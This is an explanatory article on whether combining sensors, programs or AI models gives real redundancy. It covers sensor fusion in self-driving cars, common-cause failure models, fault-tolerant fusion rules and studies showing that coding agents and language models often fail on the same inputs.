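# Redundancy and correlated failure: does combining sensors or AI models make a system robust?

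## What is fusion, and what protection is it supposed to give?

Fusion means combining the data or outputs of several components, such as sensors, AI models or ordinary programs, into one result. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) lists fewer detection errors and higher reliability as two goals of fusing sensor data. An extra sensor can make a system more accurate when all its sensors work but still leave it unable to do its task when one fails. Protection against failure requires redundancy, which means having more components than the task needs, so that the system can still do the task when some of them fail.

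A self-driving car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar approaches a pedestrian at dusk. The lidar and radar both detect an object in the lane, but the camera's software detects an empty road. At least one sensor is wrong, and the car has very little time to brake.

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla relies on cameras alone, has used such disagreements as an argument against the other sensors. Electrek (2025) quotes him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that the ambiguity increases risk. Waymo runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras are not enough for driverless service at scale. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that Waymo has 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than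 human drivers would cause over the same 220 million miles. That figure covers the whole car, so it does not show how much the extra sensors contribute or how the car settles disagreements between sensors.

### What the three sensors measure

A camera records colour and fine detail, which software needs to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a single image does not measure distance directly, and darkness, glare, rain and fog all degrade it. A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. It works day and night, but it records no colour, and heavy rain or fog weakens it. A radar sends out radio waves and measures distance, direction and, from the shift in the echo's frequency, speed. Fog and snow affect it little, but its picture is coarse, so it can detect that something ahead is moving at walking pace without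 showing what it is.

Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the sensors in bad conditions as follows:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Night | Medium | High | High |

According to these ratings, two of the three sensors do badly in fog, but the ratings are coarse and hardware varies. Electrek reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has shown an example from a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Even so, fog is a plausible common cause, meaning one event that makes several components fail together.

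### One pedestrian through early, feature-level and late fusion

Engineers can combine the sensors at different stages. Wei and colleagues describe each version as the same operations in a different order. An encoder E turns data into features, the numbers a neural network uses internally to represent patterns such as edges and shapes. A decoder H turns features into an output, such as a labelled box around an object. A fusion function G merges its inputs. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the raw data from the three sensors, and Z is the final result.

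In early fusion, Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂, D₃))). Software uses the known positions of the sensors to project the lidar points onto the camera image, so that the pixels showing the pedestrian's coat also have a distance. One network processes the merged data and reports a pedestrian at 20 metres. If the alignment is off, the distance is assigned to the wrong pixels. The system never produces a detection from the camera alone.

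Feature-level fusion computes Z = H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂), E(D₃))). Each sensor has its own encoder. The camera's features might represent an upright shape with the texture of clothing, the lidar's might represent a cluster of points about as tall as a person, and the radar's might represent slow movement across the lane. The network merges these features, often on a shared overhead map of the road, before decoding them into a pedestrian. Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used method, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most recent camera-radar models use it. Dolgov's description of Waymo's cars also fits this method, with an encoder for each type of sensor followed by a single fused view.

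In late fusion, Z = G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)), H(E(D₃))). The camera system returns a box labelled "pedestrian", and the lidar and radar systems return finished detections of their own. Software must then work out whether these are the same object. A common method, described in *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), projects the lidar's box onto the image and accepts a match if the two boxes overlap by more than a set amount. If they overlap too little, the system may count one person as two objects. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists robustness to missing data as the advantage of late fusion and inconsistent decisions as its drawback. Late fusion also discards information early. Faint traces of a pedestrian in all three data streams might have been enough together, but each detector may dismiss its own. However, late fusion gives engineers three separate answers to compare.

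### The rules that turn several answers into one

Suppose each detector returns a score from 0 to 1 for a pedestrian ahead: 0.1 from the camera, 0.1 from the lidar and 0.95 from the radar. The car brakes if the fused score is above 0.5. A majority vote finds no pedestrian, and the median (the middle value) is 0.1, so the car doesn't brake under either method. The average is 0.38, which is also too low, although the radar has raised it to nearly four times the score from each of the other two sensors. The maximum is 0.95, so the car brakes if the system uses the highest score.

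The best rule depended on which sensors were wrong. If the radar picked up a stray echo, taking the maximum made the car brake for an obstacle that wasn't there. If fog had weakened both the camera and the lidar, the majority vote and the median overrode the radar, the only sensor that still worked.

A trained combiner is a model that learns from examples how to weigh its inputs. Early and feature-level systems usually contain one, because no simple vote applies to raw data or features. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that merges camera, lidar and radar inputs over time. An engineer can answer Musk's question for a majority vote by reading the rule, but has to run experiments to answer it for a trained combiner, because the answer depends on the network's parameters and may change from one scene to the next.

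### Redundant or complementary?

Castanedo reports a classification by the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte, in which sources are redundant if they give information about the same target and complementary if they cover different parts of the scene. This definition of redundancy is too loose for questions of failure. A camera and a lidar may both point at the same pedestrian, while only the camera data show that it is a person and only the lidar data give an exact distance. Under a stricter definition, components are redundant for a task if each can do it without the others, and complementary if each supplies a part that the others lack.

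Mobileye, which supplies car makers, makes much the same distinction in *True Redundancy*, arguing that the industry often presents complementary sensors as redundant. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and it wants to combine both systems in one vehicle. This is marketing, but the test behind it is sound, because anyone can switch off one system and check whether the car still drives. The design also shows that redundancy depends on which parts are being compared. Mobileye's two systems are meant to back each other up, while radar and lidar complement each other within one of them.

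Waymo's different types of sensor can partly cover for one another. Waymo (2026), introducing its sixth-generation system, calls lidar and radar "necessary redundancy" for times when a camera's view is limited, and Dolgov showed a car with a tree branch caught on it that used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Dolgov also said of the different types of sensor that "they're not backups to each other". These statements are compatible, because a car may have enough sensing left to get back to the depot but not enough for normal service, and lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light however many points it collects. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, claims that a vehicle with low-level fusion has to stop driving immediately when a sensor system fails. Dolgov's example shows that this claim is too strong, although one example does not establish how often such a car would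 cope.

Systems built for accuracy tend to be complementary, because the sensor that improves a benchmark score most is the one that measures what the others cannot. Training then pushes the network to take distance from the lidar and object type from the camera, since that is where each is best. Unless the designers also train and test with sensors missing, nothing rewards the network for working without one of them. The result may be an excellent detector that uses three sensors but has no redundancy, even before one of them fails.

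A design can include both kinds. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A "comfort channel" fuses all the sensors for everyday driving, while separate camera, lidar and radar channels each supply a safety check. If the car violates two or more of these checks, it switches to a safe fallback path.

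### Silent or wrong, by accident or on purpose

A component abstains when it returns no answer. If the system recognises the abstention, it can rely on the remaining components, slow down or hand control to a driver. A confident wrong answer is harder to deal with, because nothing in the output marks it as faulty and the fusion rule gives it full weight. A system needs only two redundant components to tolerate one abstaining, but at least three to outvote one that is wrong. In practice, an abstention can be hard to distinguish from an answer. When a lidar gets no reflections from a patch of road, the patch may be empty or something may be blocking the laser.

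*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, similarly distinguishes attacks that make a measurement unavailable from spoofing attacks, in which a false signal produces readings that look legitimate.

Accidents and attacks have to be analyzed differently, even when their effects look identical. Engineers can estimate the rate of accidental faults from test drives. An attacker, however, chooses the place, the moment and the component, so a combination of circumstances that test drivers meet once in 100,000 encounters is still a concern if someone can cause it deliberately. Redundancy may still help against attacks. Xiao and colleagues note that deceiving several sensors at once is difficult, even when they are of the same general kind, because different sensor models respond to different interference.

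### The same idea without sensors

In an ensemble, several models receive the same input and a rule combines their outputs. For example, three image classifiers may vote on a photograph, or three language models on the answer to a question. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies this idea to cars. Its design uses several different AI perception models and a voter, so that no single model can make the main perception system fail. Because the models may contradict one another and are all AI, the design adds a conventional, non-AI path as a fallback.

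A camera and a radar measure different physical quantities, but the models in an ensemble all process the same input, so if someone tampers with it, every model receives the tampered version. Any independence between the models has to come from differences in how developers built and trained them.

### The assumption underneath

Werling and colleagues use a small worked example to show what redundancy can offer. In 1,000 representative encounters with a pedestrian, three sensors miss the person 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails if at least two miss:

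p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one failure in 90,000 encounters, estimated from a test of 1,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the combined system as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure.

The hundredfold saving comes from multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume independence in a "first analysis" because the sensors work on different principles, they call the channels of a later example only "(mostly) independent", and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar calculation using hours between failures. Two independent sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours. If the sensing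 were redundant but not independent, a single channel would have to reach 100 million hours. Mobileye likewise promises to validate its system with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions. Because a company that can defend the independence assumption needs far less testing, there is good reason to examine that defence closely.

All these designs assume that the components will not all be wrong at once. A two-out-of-three vote also requires that at most one sensor is wrong, since two wrong sensors decide the result. Correlated failure, in which components fail together more often than they would by chance, can therefore remove much of the calculated protection.

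A redundancy-failure attack defeats a combined system through what its components share or through the way the system combines them. An attacker has three routes. If the fused result mostly follows one component, the attacker only has to deceive that one, however many others are working. Xiao and colleagues cite a navigation system in which satellite positioning became dominant when the other sensors' estimates were uncertain. An attacker can also use a shared cause, such as electrical interference that spreads through the wiring to every redundant sensor. Finally, an attacker can target the fusion rule. Under a maximum rule, for instance, one false detection stops the car, so each added sensor gives an attacker another way to stop it.

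Researchers have studied these routes less than attacks on single sensors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found that only a few examined fusion itself. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), covers more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It lists the fragility of fusion among the problems that researchers have overlooked.

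## How much protection is lost when failures are correlated?

Werling and colleagues calculated that a vote among three sensors would miss a pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters if the sensors fail independently. We can see how much this depends on independence by considering three identical components that each fail on a fraction p of occasions. A majority vote among them fails when at least two fail on the same occasion.

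Under independence, one particular pair fails while the third component works with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three components fail with probability p³, so the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, so the vote is about 34 times less likely to fail than a single component. With five components, at least three have to fail for the vote to fail, which makes it about 1,000 times less likely to fail than a single component.

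### A share of failures with a common cause

The beta-factor model adds one number to this calculation. A share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that makes all the components fail at once, and the remaining failures are independent. The vote then fails if the common cause occurs or if at least two components happen to fail separately. Ignoring the tiny chance of both, the probability is

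βp + 3q² − 2q³, where q = (1 − β)p

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and separate failures contribute 0.00024. The total is about 0.00124, so the vote is only 8 times better than one component. Adding components reduces only the smaller term:

| Components in the vote | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
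| 3 | 0.000298 | 0.00124 |
| 5 | 0.0000099 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.00000034 | 0.00100 |

Adding components cannot bring the probability below βp, so the improvement over a single component is at most a factor of 1/β, which is 10 here.

Designs that stack many weak safeguards lose the most protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten AI safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Even if only 1% of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten (β = 0.01), the probability would be about 0.001, ten million times higher than if the failures were independent.

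β must be estimated from data, and little data is available. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites reported values between 0.07 and 0.4. He also repeats a design example in which a two-out-of-three system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers who assumed independence could use components that fail on 1.8% of demands, but with a realistic allowance for common causes they would need components that fail on less than 0.5%.

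Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For transmitters that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, they suggest a β of 15%, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. If p = 0.01, the higher β cuts the advantage of a two-out-of-three vote from about 12-fold to about 6-fold. Their values for valves, fire dampers and detectors range from 11% to 20%, in each case more than double the handbook's. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had very many, so an average β may be far off for any one site.

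Figures from nuclear power can be much lower. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1% of failure events disable two motor-driven pumps together in one particular way. For failures with environmental causes, the share is about 3.5%. The nuclear industry mostly uses successors to the beta factor that give separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing, because a common cause does not always disable all of them. Recorded common-cause events at US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less data for their estimates.

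Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose the manufacturer of the components in the table halves the probability of independent failure, from 0.009 to 0.0045, but the probability of common-cause failure stays at 0.001. Each component now fails 0.55% of the time instead of 1%, but β rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The vote's failure probability falls only from 0.00124 to 0.00106. It would fall further if the work that improved the components also removed common faults, but Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether such work does.

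### Why independent work can produce correlated failures

The beta factor measures how often components fail together but does not explain why. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proposes an explanation for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so the programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never communicate.

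Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, defined as the share of all the programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on x. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use, E[θ], is the failure probability p of a randomly chosen program. On a given input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

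The first term is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. A variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard.

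Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.005 on the rest. Then p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995, almost the same as before. If failures were independent, the joint failure probability would be p², or about 0.000099. It is actually 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000025, or about 0.0025, which is roughly 25 times higher.

The failures are correlated because when one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard. Half of all failures occur on the hard 1% of inputs, so after one program fails, there is about a 50% chance that the input is hard. The chance that the second program also fails therefore rises from 1% to about 25%.

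A two-out-of-three vote is only twice as good as a single program here. Its failure probability is 0.0051, of which 0.005 comes from the hard inputs, where the vote fails half the time, just as a single program does. Adding more programs would hardly help, because a majority of any odd number still fails half the time on those inputs. If θ were 0.6 there, adding programs would make the vote worse, since the majority of a large group would almost certainly be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which reliability peaks at seven programs and falls if more are added.

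Milder variation also reduces protection. In another of their hypothetical cases, every program is correct on about 99% of inputs, and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. Bringing the vote's failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas the independence formula predicts five.

These cases rest on assumed values of θ, because Eckhardt and Lee had no data to estimate it from. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a real project can hardly estimate θ either, since that would require many independently written programs for the same task. The model therefore explains why programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but engineers can rarely use it to calculate how much more often. Recent results do fit the model's mechanism. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026),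 in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 joint failures among AI-written programs, compared with about 115 expected under independence, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

For sensors and other hardware, operating conditions take the place of inputs. Littlewood describes Hughes's model of two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too. In one extreme case, 10% of environments disable every pump and the others disable none. In the opposite case, each pump has a 10% chance of failing in every environment. A single pump fails 10% of the time in both cases, but two pumps fail together 10% of the time in the first and 1% of the time in the second. Engineers could not tell these cases apart by testing one pump at a time, and the same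 is true of testing a camera and a lidar separately when both fail in fog.

The beta-factor model is a special case of this model in which difficulty is 1 when the common cause occurs and a constant low value otherwise.

### Components with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all choose their methods from the same range, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or testing methods. Programs written with method A have a difficulty θ_A(x), and programs written with method B have a difficulty θ_B(x). One program of each kind fail together with probability

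P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that the hard 1% of inputs for method A is different from the hard 1% for method B. Each program still fails with probability 0.00995. On either method's hard inputs, both programs fail with probability 0.5 × 0.005. The overall probability of joint failure is about 0.000075, which is a quarter lower than independence predicts and 34 times lower than for two programs with the same weaknesses.

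This advantage disappears if just 1% of each method's hard inputs are hard for both, since joint failure is then as likely as under independence. If half are hard for both, joint failure is 13 times more likely than under independence.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They mention one experiment that produced a negative correlation, but they call it contrived, and it had dozens of programs to compare. Even when the covariance is positive, combining two methods that produce equally reliable programs should on average give fewer joint failures than using one method twice. Equal reliability matters because a very different but much worse second program may fail so often that two programs from the better method would have been safer.

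Cameras, lidar and radar use different physical principles, which is a form of deliberate diversity. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this reduces correlation among physical failures, but argue that it gives no assurance about design faults in the processing. For example, the developers of all three detection systems might find it hard to make them recognise a person in an unusual posture. In the pedestrian example, the sensors missed the person about twice in 1,000 encounters on average. If only 5% of those misses had a common cause, there would be one joint failure in 10,000 encounters from that cause, about nine times the total that Werling and colleagues calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a failure.

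Diversity can even make a majority vote less reliable, as Littlewood and colleagues note. Suppose programs A, B and C each fail on 1% of inputs. A and B both fail on one group of inputs, B and C on a second, and A and C on a third, with each group making up 0.5% of all inputs. All three programs never fail together, but the vote fails whenever two do, so it fails on 1.5% of inputs. Three identical copies of A would fail on only 1%. The same differences would help a system that needs only one working component, such as two separate channels that can each shut down a reactor.

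### How many independent components is a group worth?

When a system averages its components' outputs, a different formula expresses the loss as a number of components. Suppose N components estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

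σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent components would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of components:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0, the effective number of components is N. For any positive ρ, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as N grows.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models used as forecasters. Copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would count as only about 1.5. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them would count as about 2.2.

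The effective number is easy to misread. The formula describes random error around an average, so it leaves out any bias that all the components share. Begin and colleagues themselves treat it as a proxy for how a market combines its traders' forecasts. It can also make a correlation look harmless when failures are rare. If two components each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

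p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.1, ten components have an effective number of about 5, but joint failures increase by much more than a factor of two. If p = 0.01, a given pair fails together 11 times as often as it would if failures were independent, and if p = 0.001, about 100 times as often. The same correlation therefore makes the independence calculation less accurate when the components are more reliable.

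### What an attacker changes

All these figures are averages weighted by how often each input or condition occurs in ordinary use. Those frequencies don't matter when an attacker chooses the input, because a single input that the attacker can produce and on which enough components fail may defeat the system every time.

Out of a million equally likely inputs, both programs in a pair from the earlier examples would fail on an average of about 2,500 if they had the same weaknesses, about 99 if they failed independently, and about 75 if they used deliberately different methods. These differences matter a great deal for accidental failures. But an attacker who can search all the inputs needs only one that defeats both programs, so even independent components can be vulnerable.

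Probability is still useful in security because a defender does not know who will attack, what they can reach or how long they will keep trying. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that some basic results about redundancy in reliability also apply to security. Reducing the number of shared weaknesses can make an attack slower and more expensive. But the relevant probability is that of an attacker with a certain budget finding a shared weakness, which miles of ordinary driving do not measure.

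### Guarantees for a limited number of faults

Some fusion rules have guarantees that do not depend on probabilities. If at most f components are faulty, the guarantees hold whatever those components report, so the rules are useful against attacks as well as accidents.

If an aircraft has three altimeters and an attacker controls one, the attacker can move the median only within the gap between the two correct readings. Suppose those readings are 1,000 and 1,010 metres. If the third altimeter reads zero, the median is 1,000 metres and the average is 670. If it reads 9,000, the median is 1,010 and the average is 3,670.

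The median of n readings stays within the range of the correct ones as long as fewer than half are faulty. For the median to lie above every correct reading, it and all the readings above it would have to be faulty, and those make up at least half of the total. The same argument applies to a median below every correct reading. The guarantee assumes that all the sensors measure the same quantity and that the correct readings are close enough together for any value between them to be safe. An attacker who controls two of three altimeters can set the median to any value.

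*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) presents a method for combining sensors that each report an interval instead of a single number. A sensor counts as correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The combined interval therefore runs from the lowest to the highest point that at least n − f intervals contain.

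Suppose three altimeters report 990–1,010, 1,000–1,020 and 1,100–1,120 metres, and the designer allows for one fault. The fused result is 1,000–1,010, the only range that lies in two intervals. An attacker who controls the third altimeter could instead report 990–1,020, which would widen the result to 990–1,020 and make it less precise but still correct. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, and f is less than half of n, every point in at least n − f intervals lies in at least one correct interval. This limits how far an attacker can stretch the result.

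Interval fusion needs no assumption about how errors are distributed, but it needs error limits that working sensors never exceed and the right value of f. If a second altimeter falsely reported 1,105–1,125 metres, the fused interval would be 1,105–1,120, which would look precise but exclude the true altitude.

Faults are harder to tolerate when a faulty component can send different readings to different computers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (2015) compares interval fusion with methods for reaching agreement despite such faults. Without signed messages, agreement requires more than two-thirds of the components to be working, so tolerating one fault takes four components.

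Secure state estimation deals with systems that change over time. An estimator works out a vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, from sensor readings and a model of how the vehicle moves. It can always recover the state when q of its n sensors are attacked only if every set of n − 2q sensors is enough to determine the state.

To see why, suppose some group of n − 2q sensors does not determine the state. Two different states would then produce the same readings from that group. An attacker who controls q of the other 2q sensors can make them match the false state, while the remaining q match the true one. Each state then matches n − q sensors, so the estimator cannot determine which is true.

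A car with three satellite receivers, each of which can determine the car's position and speed, can tolerate an attack on one of them. If the car instead has one satellite receiver and two wheel-speed sensors, an attacker can shift every position reading by 50 metres from the start without being detected, because the speeds still agree. This second car also has three sensors, but only one measures position, so it has no redundancy for position. In its basic form, the guarantee also assumes an accurate model of the car's motion, negligible measurement noise and an attacker who keeps to the same q sensors. With noise, the estimator can at best keep its error within limits.

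A limit on the number of faulty sensors is only as credible as the claim that no single cause can exceed it. Three altimeters may be designed to tolerate one fault, but if they share a software flaw, an attacker who exploits it may make all three wrong at once. For accidental failures, the beta-factor model roughly estimates how often the limit will be exceeded. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, at least two of three altimeters are faulty about once in 800 occasions, and the median's guarantee does not apply when that happens.

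## Do separately built programs and AI models fail independently?

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. As Ron and colleagues describe it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 conditions about their geometry and decide whether to authorise a missile launch. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

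The programs failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some inputs are harder than others. A later analysis by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a small number of mistakes, mainly in the geometric calculations.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own. They kept the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random inputs. Five agent systems, using 23 AI models between them, wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed and four produced one that gave a wrong answer.

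As mentioned earlier, at least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Within each language the gap was much wider:

| Language | Programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The counts are identical and there were only 429 such inputs in total, so any two languages must have shared at least 409 of them. The same inputs therefore caused nearly all the joint failures, whichever language the agents used.

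The most common mistake concerned two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the smallest circle is about as wide as the distance between the outer two, while the circle through all three is far larger, so a program that uses it reports that the points don't fit when they do.

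Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. A program can measure an angle directly or measure the rest of the full turn. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification sets a tolerance for comparing numbers, which makes the methods disagree when the numbers are very close. The reference program used one method, so programs that used the other counted as failing, though it's debatable whether they were wrong.

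Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems still often failed on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% for pairs written by the same agent system and 55% for pairs written by different ones.

### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues also combined the programs into all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for the groups. Of the groups, 68% (11,844) had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs (27 of 48). The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among agent-written programs is useful even though the failures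 are correlated.

That conclusion is fair, but the averages overstate the benefit of voting. The worst program accounts for 56% of all single-program failures. The other 47 average about 173 failures each, much closer to the average of 131 for groups of three. Much of the improvement therefore came from two ordinary programs outvoting the worst one.

Voting removed nearly every failure outside the block of inputs affected by the shared mistake, but if two programs in a group had that mistake, the group still failed on almost every input in the block. The 5,452 groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419.

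Voting works without a trusted reference program, which most projects don't have. A developer who had one could use it to run the million tests, then choose one of the 27 programs that never failed. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program from each combination of agent system, model and language, so repeating it could give quite different counts.

### Twelve models and 224 programming problems

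Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve language models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests, they simulated majority votes among the rest.

They measured how much more reliable each vote was than its average member, then divided this by the improvement they would expect if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means that the vote delivered the whole expected gain, and 0 means that it delivered none:

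| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Using different models helped most. Changing the prompt had little effect on which tests the programs failed, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Average reliability, the share of cases in which every test for a problem was passed, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

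The benefit of voting depended heavily on which models were combined. Votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the expected gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weak models did worse in a five-program vote than its average member. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, and GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

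The independence calculation treats all tests for a problem as equally hard, so some of the missing gain must come from differences in difficulty. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected, compared with 66% on ordinary tests.

Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these programs had the same flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it. In another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models did not make that mistake.

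Failures overlapped even though contest problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, which leaves less room for the kind of ambiguity that affected the missile program. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, and the results may not apply to ordinary software, which has vaguer requirements and many more parts.

### When two language models are wrong, do they give the same answer?

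When a question has several possible answers, a vote can pick the correct one even when many models are wrong, if their votes are spread across different wrong answers. For example, if six of ten models are wrong but split evenly among three answers, the correct answer wins with four votes, whereas it loses if all six choose the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

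Even unrelated models can share more wrong answers than random choice would predict, because question writers include wrong options that look right. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter comparison. For each pair among 38 recent models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this comparison predicted.

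The excess was larger for models that wrote alike. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by compressing the models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs, because texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error on ten separate benchmarks was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared error, which was about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs. A user could therefore reduce shared error by choosing models that write differently, although even the pairs that wrote least alike did not fail independently.

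### Fifteen models on Colombian law

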